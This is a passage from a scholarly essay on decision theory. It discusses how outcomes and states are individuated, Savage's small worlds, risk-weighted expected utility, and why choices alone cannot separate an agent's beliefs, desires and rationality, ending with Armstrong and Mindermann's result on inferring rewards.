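Describing outcomes finely also causes a technical problem. To derive probabilities and utilities, Savage assumes that every way of assigning outcomes to states is an act that the agent ranks against the others. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. It is harmless if outcomes are sums of money, because we can imagine a bet that pays any sum in any state. But suppose one outcome is "£1 million without having taken a risk". The assumption then requires an act that yields this outcome if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, although anyone who chose that act would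 be taking a risk. It also requires an act that gives the daughter the treat "after a fair toss" whichever way the coin lands.

Faria argues that the assumption also brings back the Allais problem. In the earlier example, an ordinary million was worth 10, and avoiding risk added 1 to each million in option a. Under Savage's assumption, some act pays an ordinary million, without this bonus, in every state. That act is worth 10 and option b is worth 10.1, so the agent must prefer b. But this requires her to compare b with a guaranteed million that isn't free of risk, and it is hard to see how she could have any view about such an act.

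Broome accepts that the assumption is doubtful but replies that the expected utility formula doesn't imply it. A person's preferences could fit the formula even if she had none about impossible acts. He thinks someone could probably derive the formula without the assumption, though Faria notes that he offers no proof. Dreier might say that we can have preferences about things we could never choose, and Filipović observes that Savage's theory already relies on such preferences. But it is much easier to imagine a cosy evening at home with no mountain trip to turn down than a fair toss that only one child could win.

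### Coarse outcomes and attitudes to risk

If the agent cares about risk, we could put this concern into the rule for evaluating options and leave the outcomes coarse. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory of this kind. As well as probabilities and utilities, her agents have a risk function r, which represents how much weight they give to the better possible results of an act. If we list an act's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂ and x₃, its risk-weighted expected utility is

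REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + p₃) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of x₂ and x₃. The agent is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so it counts in full. Each improvement on it counts according to r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. For example, a bet that pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, is worth 50 by expected utility but only 0.25 × 100 = 25 to her.

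Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning £1 million a utility of 1, and winning £5 million a utility of 2. The Allais options then have the following values.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility, with r(p) = p² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.89 + 0.20 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| c | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| d | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

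With these utilities, an agent who maximises expected utility chooses b and d. The cautious agent chooses a and d, as people commonly do, and a million pounds is the same outcome in every row.

Richard Pettigrew replied that we can redescribe Buchak's agents as maximising expected utility. He treats each outcome, together with the act that leads to it, as a more specific outcome, and adjusts its utility to include the agent's attitude to risk. For option b, the adjusted utilities are 0 for nothing, 1.09 for £1 million and 0.2 for £5 million. Their expected value is 0.9701 + 0.02 = 0.9901, which agrees with the table.

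Buchak objects that these adjusted utilities don't measure anything recognisable. In this example, £1 million has a higher adjusted utility than £5 million. Subtracting 1 from all the original utilities shouldn't change this ranking, since it makes no difference to the agent's preferences, but the adjusted utilities become −1.99, 0 and 0.1, and £5 million now ranks highest. If there is a fact about how she ranks the finer outcomes, the adjusted utilities can't represent it. Buchak thinks the alternatives are also unattractive. If we can divide outcomes as finely as we like and assign them any utilities, we can attribute almost any utilities and probabilities to the same person.

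Buchak's theory still requires fine outcomes in some cases. In the mother's case, if either child's getting the treat is worth 5, tossing a coin is worth 5 + r(0.5) × 0 = 5, the same as picking a child. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, point out that on this theory a lottery can never be worth more than its best prize, so the theory can't explain a preference for a fair lottery. Maurice's holidays involve no risk, so the value of each is just its utility, and no utilities fit his cyclic preferences unless we split one of the outcomes.

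Theorists also disagree about whether changing the rule is better than changing the outcomes. Faria argues that if we count the million in the Allais case as more than one outcome, two people could have the same utility function and differ only in how they perceive the options, whereas a difference in what they value should appear in their utilities. Schwarz prefers to keep the expected utility rule and put limits on the utility function, though he concedes that defining utility only over material goods may be more convenient for some purposes. He regards the two approaches as different projects that share a name. This seems right, and it means that two theorists can disagree about whether someone "maximises expected utility" without disagreeing about anything she thinks or does.

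### What might have been

The mother cares not only which child gets the treat but also that the other child could have won it. Broome would include this in the outcome. He says that an outcome can have properties that depend on what could have happened, just as a ship that rots on the sea bed without catching fire was still flammable. Faria notes that Broome later changed his mind about treating fairness this way.

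Bradley and Stefánsson develop the idea within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which doesn't use the rectangular field assumption. In Jeffrey's theory, people have beliefs and desires about propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true.

Suppose two patients, A and B, have an equal need for a hospital's only spare kidney, and many people think that the hospital should draw lots. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of the lottery is

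½ × Des(A gets the kidney in the lottery) + ½ × Des(B gets the kidney in the lottery)

and nothing requires "A gets the kidney in the lottery" to be exactly as desirable as "A gets the kidney". But Bradley and Stefánsson think that we shouldn't just add the word "fair" to the outcomes. We should explain what it is about the lottery that makes them fair. They do this by representing a possibility as a combination of what happens and what would have happened if chance events had turned out differently. With a coin toss as the lottery, the desirabilities might be as follows.

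| | A would have got it if the coin had landed the other way | B would have got it if the coin had landed the other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gets the kidney | 5 | 6 |
| B gets the kidney | 6 | 5 |

If the hospital gives the kidney to A without tossing a coin, the result is the top left cell, which is worth 5. If it tosses a coin, the result is the top right or bottom left cell, each of which is worth 6.

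The table conflicts with the principle that only what actually happens matters, which Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism. The economist Paul Samuelson relied on this idea when he defended independence in 1952. He argued that if a coin lands heads, it doesn't land tails, so what we would have received on tails shouldn't affect how we value what we receive on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson show that ethical actualism and independence are different principles and that expected utility theory, as they define it, needs both. They reject ethical actualism because regret and fairness depend on what might have been.

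In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) treat the objective chances as part of each outcome, because people can care about chances even after they know what has happened. They present this as a principled kind of redescription. In one of their examples, a mountaineer doesn't want to die but thinks a climb with no danger has little value. In another, a son doesn't want his father's spare watch but is outraged when his father decides to give it to a sibling, and is satisfied once his father agrees to toss a coin.

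This is more systematic than inventing a new label for each problem. It explains the Allais choices and the kidney lottery in the same way, and the agent's preferences among all the combinations of actual and possible events still have to satisfy Jeffrey's axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that they don't explain why what might have been should matter morally. Their theory also gives us no obvious way to criticise Herb, since he cares that he could have bought Volkswagen, and that too is a fact about what might have been.

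### When a redescription explains something

Baccelli and Mongin think principles of individuation do not fix the main defects of redescription. Redescriptions are often incomplete, because theorists split only the outcomes that cause trouble. Redescriptions also tend to save an axiom trivially, by ensuring that it never applies. Theorists often propose them without consulting existing theories of regret, risk or social norms. Baccelli and Mongin therefore test a redescription by developing it with such a theory and checking what the result implies.

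In the Allais case, splitting "nothing" into nothing with regret and nothing without regret fails this test. If someone may regret missing a guaranteed million, she may also regret missing £5 million. A full theory of regret compares what she got in each state with the best she could have got in that state. Here are the losses in utility she might regret.

| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
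| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | u(5) − u(1) | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | u(1) − u(0) |
| c | 0 | u(5) − u(1) | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | u(1) − u(0) |

The rows for a and c are identical, and so are the rows for b and d. If she wants to minimize her greatest possible regret, and the utilities are 0, 10 and 12, she chooses a over b, because a regret of 2 is smaller than a regret of 10. But for the same reason she chooses c over d. Other theories that compare options state by state have the same problem, except when the two options depend on separate draws, because the states then no longer line up as they do in the table.

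A theory of regret preserves the sure-thing principle but does not allow the choice of a and d, while a theory of disappointment does the reverse. Disappointment depends on how an outcome compares with what the same option led the agent to expect. Option b pays £1.39 million on average and d pays £0.5 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing after b. A cautious agent who wants to avoid disappointment can therefore choose a and d. But the value of an outcome then depends on what the option pays in other states, which the sure-thing principle forbids.

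This is strong evidence against the quick appeal to regret. It is less damaging to someone who writes the amount of disappointment into each outcome and admits that the principle then holds only trivially. But Baccelli and Mongin want the axiom to imply the puzzling choice once we describe the outcomes properly, so that the example supports the axiom.

Redescription does better with the dinner guest. In Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory of choice, a norm first rules out some options and the agent then chooses from the rest. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, the guest satisfies a suitably revised version of Chernoff's condition, but only trivially, because the revised condition doesn't apply to options the norm has ruled out.

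The redescription Baccelli and Mongin find most promising concerns a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". According to the sure-thing principle, adding yellow to both bets shouldn't reverse the preference. Under the redescription, we first ask which balls are in the urn, then describe each bet by the chance of winning it would give with those balls.

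| Bet | Two black | One black, one yellow | Two yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The popular bets are the ones whose chances don't depend on the contents of the urn. An agent who dislikes uncertainty about her chances, as cautious people dislike uncertainty about money, will choose them. Baccelli and Mongin connect this redescription with second-order expected utility, an existing generalisation of Savage's theory. They say the redescription succeeds because it redescribes the states as well as the outcomes.

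### Limits that don't depend on the agent's preferences

Filipović argues that every limit on redescription faces a dilemma. If the agent's own interests determine which outcomes differ, the same interests also determine how the agent ranks them. The division and the ranking are then unlikely to conflict, so the axioms will rule out very little. If something else determines which outcomes differ, we need a theory of what people should care about, and rationality is no longer just consistency. Such a theory would also depend on context, because what counts as cowardly varies from place to place.

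Filipović prefers to individuate outcomes as things that a person can choose and exchange regardless of the alternatives. A stolen hundred dollars can still differ from a gift of a hundred dollars, but staying home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down. This limit doesn't depend on Maurice's preferences. It also fits the money-pump argument, a traditional defence of transitivity. Maurice would pay a little to swap mountaineering for Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for home. If someone then offered him mountaineering, he would pay again to accept it and avoid being a coward, which would leave him where he started but with less money.

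Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, because the new offer turns staying at home into a cowardly act. He compares it to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the exploiter knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. But he doesn't conclude that Maurice is irrational, since Maurice could avoid the trap by settling for the first acceptable holiday. He also cites a review of more than 100 studies that found no evidence of people losing money this way. So we can use exchangeable goods as a fixed unit, but we still need a reason to think preferences among them should always be transitive.

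Rules that distinguish outcomes only by money or physical differences don't depend on what the agent prefers, but they leave out things she may reasonably care about. Dreier, Pettit and Mamou avoid this by deferring to her concerns. The limits they set don't depend on any particular choice, since she can be wrong about what she cares about or choose against it, but they do depend on her preferences as a whole. Buchak, Bradley and Stefánsson change how we evaluate options, but the agent's attitudes still determine which differences matter. Only Broome's justifiers, in the thick sense, are meant to be independent of her preferences and still include everything worth caring about. We can identify them only as well as we can judge what is worth caring about.

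A critic can therefore accuse Herb of two mistakes. The critic can say that Herb doesn't really care which shares he turned down, which is a claim about Herb's preferences that talking to him might settle. Or the critic can say that Herb does care but shouldn't, which requires an argument about what is worth wanting that no consistency axiom provides.

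## How much of the world a decision problem must include

Describing an outcome as "a week in Rome" leaves open how Maurice's life goes. He may catch a cold there, or meet someone he later marries. So a theorist who has decided how finely to describe an outcome must also decide how far into the future, and how far beyond the immediate choice, the description should extend.

In the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) introduces the problem with an omelette. A man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Two states, that the egg is good and that it is rotten, seem to be enough if he knows whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. If he isn't sure, he needs four. He will also have to decide what to do about breakfast if the omelette is ruined,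 so "break it into the bowl" should be several acts, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong".

The theory has no rule for where to stop expanding a decision problem. In the limit, each person makes a single decision, how to live, by choosing a plan that covers every contingency. Savage calls the world of this decision the grand world. He thinks trying to decide this way would be ridiculous, because we can't even plan a picnic or a game of chess so thoroughly. We instead use small worlds, which leave out most distinctions between states. If a cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of her small world. In the world of all twelve eggs, it covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven.

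A small world also simplifies outcomes. In another of Savage's examples, Jones can buy a saloon car or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep his money. The small world treats these as three definite outcomes, though their value to Jones depends on later events. The convertible will be worth more to him if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in warm country, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the cash. In the grand world, then, having the convertible is itself an act with uncertain results. Savage doubts that we ever get close to an outcome free of uncertainty.

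### When a small world gives the wrong probabilities

Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet one are equally likely. A convertible is worth 30 to him in a dry summer and 10 in a wet one, and having no car is worth 0. Someone offers him a choice of two free tickets, one that wins the convertible if the summer is dry and one that wins it if the summer is wet. The first ticket has an expected utility of 15 and the second has 5, so he takes the first.

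An analyst who treats "convertible" as a single outcome gives it a utility of 20, its average value. To explain why the dry-summer ticket is worth 15 to Jones, she has to conclude that he thinks a dry summer has a probability of 3/4. The general formula is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P(B) is the grand-world probability of an event B, Q(B) is the probability that the small-world analysis attributes to the agent, and h and g are two prizes, here the convertible and no car. E(h − g) is the expected difference in their value, and E(h − g | B) is that difference if B happens. For a dry summer, this gives 1/2 × 30/20 = 3/4.

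The two probabilities agree when the expected difference in value between the prizes is the same whichever small-world event happens. Savage calls a small world that satisfies both this condition and his axioms a microcosm. He gives an example of a small world that satisfies the axioms but not the condition. The grand-world states are the points of a square, the small world groups them into vertical lines, and every prize is a multiple of one prize whose value can vary across the square. If that value rises steadily from zero at the left edge, the small-world analysis gives the left half a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

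The mistake doesn't show in Jones's choice of tickets, because 3/4 × 20 is the correct 15. Savage was somewhat surprised to find that the small-world utilities are always right in this way. The mistake would show if the prize were cash worth 18 to Jones in any weather. The analyst would predict that Jones would much rather win it in a dry summer, but Jones would be indifferent.

Savage thinks we are unlikely to be misled like this in practice. In an ordinary lottery, for example, the number on the winning ticket has no effect on how much the winner enjoys the car. But he admits he can't find a usable test for his condition, because checking it would mean taking the grand world much too seriously.

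In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct their small worlds as well as their probabilities and preferences. On this view, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares someone's decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be poor, and other arguments are sometimes better. Shafer could say that the analyst's analogy is poor because, in a game of chance, a prize is worth the same whichever number comes up. He needn't suppose that Jones had exact grand-world values all along.

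*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) argues that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds and that modern theorists are wrong to apply it everywhere. Binmore is right about how Savage thought people could use the theory. But although Savage ridiculed planning one's whole life in detail, he still used the grand world as the standard for judging small ones.

In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce turned this standard into a condition on rationality, proposing that a small-world preference is rational only if it would survive in the grand world. A critic can then fault Jones for preferring the convertible by naming one omitted consideration that would reverse his preference, such as the cost of repairs. Showing that his preference is rational is much harder, because it requires ruling out every such consideration.

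### Dividing possibilities

Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't need final outcomes, because the desirability of having the convertible is always an average over more specific ways of having it. Suppose we divide the dry summer into one with a long holiday (probability 0.2, desirability 45) and one without (probability 0.3, desirability 20). Together they contribute 9 + 6 = 15, the same as the undivided dry summer (0.5 × 30), so the convertible is still worth 20 overall, and further divisions won't change this. Savage's grand-world calculation is also a weighted average, so dividing its states further doesn't change the result either. But in his small worlds a convertible must be equally good in every state, whereas Jeffrey lets its desirability vary.

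This doesn't guarantee that Jones's first estimate was right. If he valued the convertible at 20 without thinking about holidays and gets 26 when he includes them, Jeffrey's theory implies that he has made a mistake but doesn't determine which number to correct.

Dividing a possibility is harmless here because its probability is divided among its parts, which can't happen if the agent has no probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, examines the Laplace rule, which gives every state equal probability when an agent has no idea how likely each one is. Suppose a ball is red or blue, and you can choose one of two tickets with these utilities.

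| Ticket | Red | Blue | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 4 |

You should take ticket A. Now suppose we count light blue and dark blue as separate states, although each ticket pays the same for either shade.

| Ticket | Red | Light blue | Dark blue | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Now you should take ticket B, though you have learned nothing about the ball. If you had already given blue a probability of 1/2, you might have given each shade 1/4, and ticket A would still have had the higher expected value, 5 to 4.

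The usual response is to reject the Laplace rule, but Gustafsson proves that its rivals have trouble too. Suppose one ticket pays 2 if a ball is red and 1 if it is blue, and another pays 1 for red and 2 for blue. Someone with no idea which colour is likelier should be indifferent between them. If splitting blue makes no difference, she should also be indifferent between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), where the numbers are the payments for red, light blue and dark blue. Now suppose a third ticket pays (2, 2, 1), and adding it doesn't change how she ranks the others. It swaps the payments for red and dark blue in (1, 2, 2), so she should be indifferent between those two as well. By transitivity, she is then indifferent between (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1). But she ought to prefer (2, 2, 1), because it pays more if the ball is light blue and never pays less.

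Maximin, the rule Hempel applied to his urns, avoids the contradiction because this last step fails under it. Splitting a state never changes a ticket's worst payment, but the extra payment for light blue also doesn't raise a ticket's rank. Counting outcomes instead of states has the same defect, because each of these tickets has two possible outcomes, 2 and 1.

Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. But someone could offer a bet on almost any distinction, such as whether a ball weighs an even number of milligrams, so there would be an enormous number of states. If we considered only the available options, the ranking of two options could depend on which others were available. A rule that weights possibilities equally therefore has no definite implications until we have a reason to count them one way rather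 than another. The same is true of arguments that count the goals a trained machine might acquire.

### Simplifying a decision

A small world saves work because we can replace a complicated prospect with one number. Briggs argues that the sure-thing principle lets us do this. In Briggs's example, which Buchak reproduces, a shopper is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt. The yogurt may be cursed, and it may come with a free topping, which may contain the additive E212. Not buying is worth 0, and buying has these utilities:

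| | Topping with E212 | Topping without E212 | No topping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursed | −50 | −30 | −45 |
| Not cursed | 10 | 30 | 15 |

If the three columns have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 whether or not the yogurt is cursed, the shopper can replace the top row with its average, −42.5, and the bottom row with its average, 17.5. If the chance of a curse is 20%, buying is worth 0.2 × −42.5 + 0.8 × 17.5 = 5.5. She can work out each row separately because, by the sure-thing principle, the value of a cursed yogurt doesn't depend on what happens if the yogurt isn't cursed.

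Briggs objects that people who maximise risk-weighted expected utility can't simplify like this, because the weight they give an outcome depends on how it ranks among all the others. With r(p) = p², the worst outcome, −50, has a weight of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If the utility of a cursed yogurt with no topping fell from −45 to −55, the weight of the −50 outcome would drop to 0.9² − 0.85² = 0.0875, although that outcome hadn't changed.

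Buchak replies that some simplifications still work. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so the change only shifts weight among the cursed outcomes. The shopper can therefore evaluate the cursed and uncursed cases separately and add the results. She can't divide the problem by topping in the same way, because outcomes with and without topping are interleaved in her ranking. Buchak thinks we would naturally approach the problem by separating the cursed and uncursed cases, since the curse matters far more than the topping.

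This is a good answer for the yogurt. But the shopper has to know roughly how the detailed outcomes rank before she can tell which simplification is safe, and working out that ranking is part of the work she hoped to avoid.

### Possibilities the agent hasn't thought of

Savage's cook must think of the possibility that one rotten egg spoils the omelette before he can add a state for it. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, regards standard decision theory as essentially correct for agents who are aware of all their options and of every relevant possibility, and who have precise opinions about them. Most of us are not like this, and Bradley denies that rationality requires us to be aware of everything.

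A doctor thinks that a child's rash is measles, with probability 0.6, or rubella, with probability 0.4. A colleague then mentions a third disease that she has never heard of. Unlike splitting blue into two shades, this adds a possibility that wasn't part of either existing one, and her probabilities already add up to 1. She could reduce both in proportion, so that if the new disease gets 0.1, measles gets 0.54 and rubella 0.36. But if the new disease causes the symptom that made her suspect measles, measles should lose a larger share of its probability than rubella. Her old probabilities don't determine how much probability to give the new disease or how much to take from each of the others.

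If the grand world includes possibilities the agent has never thought of, and the third disease would have changed her choice of treatment, Joyce's condition seems to make her original choice irrational, which is too harsh. Bradley starts from the agent's own understanding of the problem and doesn't try to tell her what the problem really is.

We could instead limit the grand world to what the agent can think about. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, hold that a theory should be able to represent every proposition the agent can entertain, and should exclude events the agent considers impossible. But the doctor could entertain the third disease as soon as her colleague described it, so "can entertain" is as hard to pin down as Hempel's "would accept after suitable questions". We can judge her choice better by asking which possibilities she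 had thought of or had some reason to look for.

### What a total goal can leave out

Most of the aims and norms in what Hempel calls a person's total objective don't affect a given choice. Suppose Jones is deciding whether to buy a car, and he also hopes his sister will pass an exam. Her passing would add 100 to his utility, and he thinks she has an even chance. Buying the car won't affect her result, and her result won't affect how much he enjoys the car. Including the exam adds 50 to the expected utility of every option, so he can leave it out. Clara can likewise ignore her norm against stealing when she decides whether to take her own umbrella.

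Jones's purchase doesn't affect the weather, but he can't ignore the weather, because it changes how much better off he would be with a convertible. So his goal doesn't have to cover everything, but it must cover both what his options affect and whatever changes how much those effects matter to him. He can include these other factors as separate states or average over them.

This answer assumes that he maximises expected utility. A cautious woman might instead maximise risk-weighted expected utility, with r(p) = p². Suppose she can have either 3 units of utility for certain or a coin toss that gives her 10 or nothing. By itself, the toss is worth r(0.5) × 10 = 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, so she takes the 3.

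Suppose her sister is taking the same exam, and she cares about it as much as Jones does. If she takes the 3, she ends up with 3 or 103, which is worth 3 + 0.25 × 100 = 28. If she tosses the coin, she ends up with 0, 10, 100 or 110, all equally likely, which is worth 0.5625 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.0625 × 10 = 28.75. She should therefore toss the coin, although the coin has nothing to do with the exam. Even a choice this small may require her to consider everything else she cares about and is uncertain of.

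## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs, goals and rationality

Even if we settled which beliefs and goals to count and how finely to describe them, we would still have to find out which ones a particular person has, largely by watching what she does. Hempel points out in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that behaviour can test claims about beliefs and goals only in pairs. Suppose we think Henry wants a drink of water, but he refuses the glass we offer him. He may not be thirsty, or he may be thirsty but think the glass contains gin. Wanting water leads him to drink only if he believes the glass contains drinkable water and has no stronger reason to refuse it. Similarly, a man who believes the streets are slushy will put on galoshes only if he wants to go out and keep his feet dry.

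It is still possible to find out what Henry believes. If we already have good evidence about one member of the pair, we can test the other. For example, if we know that Henry tries to tell the truth, we can ask him what he thinks is in the glass. But then we are using a claim about one of his goals, honesty, to discover one of his beliefs.

Both tests also assume that Henry acts sensibly. We infer that he isn't thirsty because a thirsty man who knew the glass contained water would drink it. Hempel worried that this assumption makes "A was a rational agent", the premise he had added to Dray's explanations in Schema R, true by convention. Whenever someone seemed irrational, we would conclude that we were wrong about his beliefs or goals. Hempel replied that we sometimes give up the assumption that he acted rationally instead, as when he overlooks one of his own beliefs or goals or makes a mistake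 in his reasoning.

The reply works when we have separate evidence about what the person believes and wants. We can call the woman who drives towards the closed bridge irrational because we saw her read about the closure that morning. If her driving were our only evidence, the reply wouldn't help us choose between the explanations.

### Trading probabilities against utilities

Even if we assume that a person is perfectly rational and know every choice she would make, we may not be able to work out her beliefs. Using Savage's theorem, we would infer them from the events on which she would rather win a prize. But if the prize is an umbrella, she may prefer to win it in the rain because that is when she needs it, rather than because she thinks rain is likely.

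The problem is just as serious with money. A trader can sell umbrellas, for a profit of £8 if it rains and £2 if it is dry, or ice cream, for a profit of £0 if it rains and £6 if it is dry. Two different descriptions of her predict the same choice. In the first, she gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values every pound at one unit of utility. In the second, she gives rain a probability of 0.8 and values a pound at 0.625 units if it rains and 2.5 if it is dry.

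| Stock | Description | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| umbrellas | first | 0.5 × 8 | 0.5 × 2 | 5 |
| ice cream | first | 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 × 6 | 3 |
| umbrellas | second | 0.8 × 5 | 0.2 × 5 | 5 |
| ice cream | second | 0.8 × 0 | 0.2 × 15 | 3 |

The two descriptions imply the same choices in every case she could face, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. In general, we can replace her probabilities P with any probabilities P′ that give every state some chance, without changing the implied choices, if we multiply all her utilities in each state s by P(s)/P′(s). Bradley uses this method to show that any agent who satisfies Savage's axioms can be described as thinking all states equally likely.

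Savage's axiom on this requires only that the trader rank prizes in the same order whatever the weather, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change their order. To get a unique probability function, Savage has to choose the description on which each prize has the same utility in every state. Bradley calls this choice arbitrary, since none of the axioms require it. He concludes that someone who satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility relative to some probabilities, which may not be her actual degrees of belief.

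The analyst who misjudged Jones's probabilities could discover her mistake by offering him cash instead of a convertible. But she would have to assume that cash is worth the same to him in any weather, and none of his choices could confirm that assumption.

We might try to describe prizes so fully that the state makes no further difference to their value. When Robert Aumann raised a related objection in a 1971 letter, Savage suggested that a consequence is ultimately an experience. Bradley answers that he generally prefers being amused to being sad, but not if a close friend has just died. He also points out that we can't tell from someone's choices how she conceives of her options. The trader may think that selling umbrellas will annoy the shop next door, and then her options are not the ones in our table. We could ask her, but then we would no longer be relying on behaviour alone.

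### The Jeffrey–Bolker result

Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't need prizes that keep the same value in every state, because its agents have preferences between propositions, such as "it will be sunny" and "it will be sunny or cloudy". The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out when such preferences fit a probability function P and a desirability function Des. They don't fix either function completely. Suppose we give a proposition that is certain to be true a desirability of 0. Then for suitable values of a constant c, the following functions fit the same preferences:

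P*(X) = P(X) × [1 + c × Des(X)]

Des*(X) = Des(X) / [1 + c × Des(X)]

Here is an example with c = 0.25.

| Tomorrow's weather | P | Des | P* | Des* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sunny | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| cloudy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| rainy | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

On the original figures, sun and rain are equally likely, and rain is as bad as sun is good. On the new ones, sun is three times as likely as rain, but rain is three times as bad as sun is good. Either way, "it will be sunny or rainy" has a desirability of 0, the same as "it will be cloudy". The other preferences also stay the same, because multiplying probability by desirability gives the same result with both sets of figures. So a person's preferences may not even determine whether she thinks sun is more likely than rain.

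There is less freedom here than in the trader's case. The expression in square brackets has to be positive, or some probabilities would be negative or zero. With desirabilities between −2 and 2, c must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so transformations of this kind can't raise the probability of rain to one half or above. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, the only value of c that works is 0, and the preferences fix the probabilities. But it would be strange if we could discover how likely someone considers rain only when there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for her.

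James Joyce's solution is to start with comparisons of belief as well as preferences. If the woman in the example thinks sun and rain equally likely, c has to be 0. But this treats her beliefs as a separate source of evidence that her preferences can't replace.

### What interpreters assume

Philosophers who have tried to infer a person's beliefs and desires together have all relied on something besides the person's choices. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey assumed that people do what they expect to best satisfy their desires. He looked for a proposition that a person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers cake to bread but doesn't mind whether she gets cake on heads and bread on tails or the other way round. Ramsey would conclude that she gives heads a probability of one half. He used such propositions to measure a person's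 desires and then her other beliefs.

Someone who thought heads had a probability of 0.8, but cared four times as much about what she ate if the coin landed tails, would also be indifferent between the two bets. Ramsey excluded this case by requiring that she not care how the coin lands, other things being equal. This is very plausible for coins, but we know it from what people are like rather than from her choices, since she never gets to choose how the coin lands.

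Davidson considered an interpreter who doesn't understand the speaker's language either. Whether Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" depends on both what he believes and what the sentence means. To separate the two, the interpreter applies a principle of charity, assuming that Kurt's beliefs are mostly consistent and, in plain matters, mostly true. If Kurt accepts the sentence when it is raining near him and rejects it when it isn't, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

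In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked what we could conclude about the beliefs, desires and language of a man called Karl if we knew all the physical facts about him. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had with his evidence and upbringing, so he may have many false beliefs if his evidence was misleading. Another principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does.

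If the trader has read a forecast that gave rain a 50% chance, Lewis's principle favours the first description of her. The second description is also less plausible because people don't usually care four times as much about a pound on a dry day as on a wet one. These are good reasons, but they depend on her being like us. If she distrusts forecasts, or has a debt that falls due only if the weather stays dry, we may choose the wrong description and still predict all her decisions about stock.

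### Planners and rewards

Ramsey and Lewis assume that people are at least roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn without this assumption. They separate a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her skill, biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy.

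Suppose a beginner keeps losing at chess, and we know which move she would make in every position. We can explain her policy in several ways.

| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| tries to get the reward but overlooks threats | winning |
| always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move she in fact makes, 0 for any other |
| always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move she in fact makes, 0 for any other |
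| makes the same moves whatever the reward | none |
| treats every reward as its opposite, and otherwise plays like a beginner | losing |

The first explanation is the one we would normally give. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate. The second makes her perfectly rational by rewarding her for whatever she does, just as we made Maurice's choices consistent by giving each option he chose a utility of 1. The third makes her perfectly perverse, and the fourth makes her indifferent. Any reward function is compatible with her policy, because we can pair it with a planner that produces her policy whatever the reward.

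All five explanations predict the same moves, so someone who only wants to predict her play doesn't need to choose between them. But a coach would point out the threats if the first were right, leave her alone if the second were, and help her lose if the fifth were. If a helper knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, for some reward function its result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

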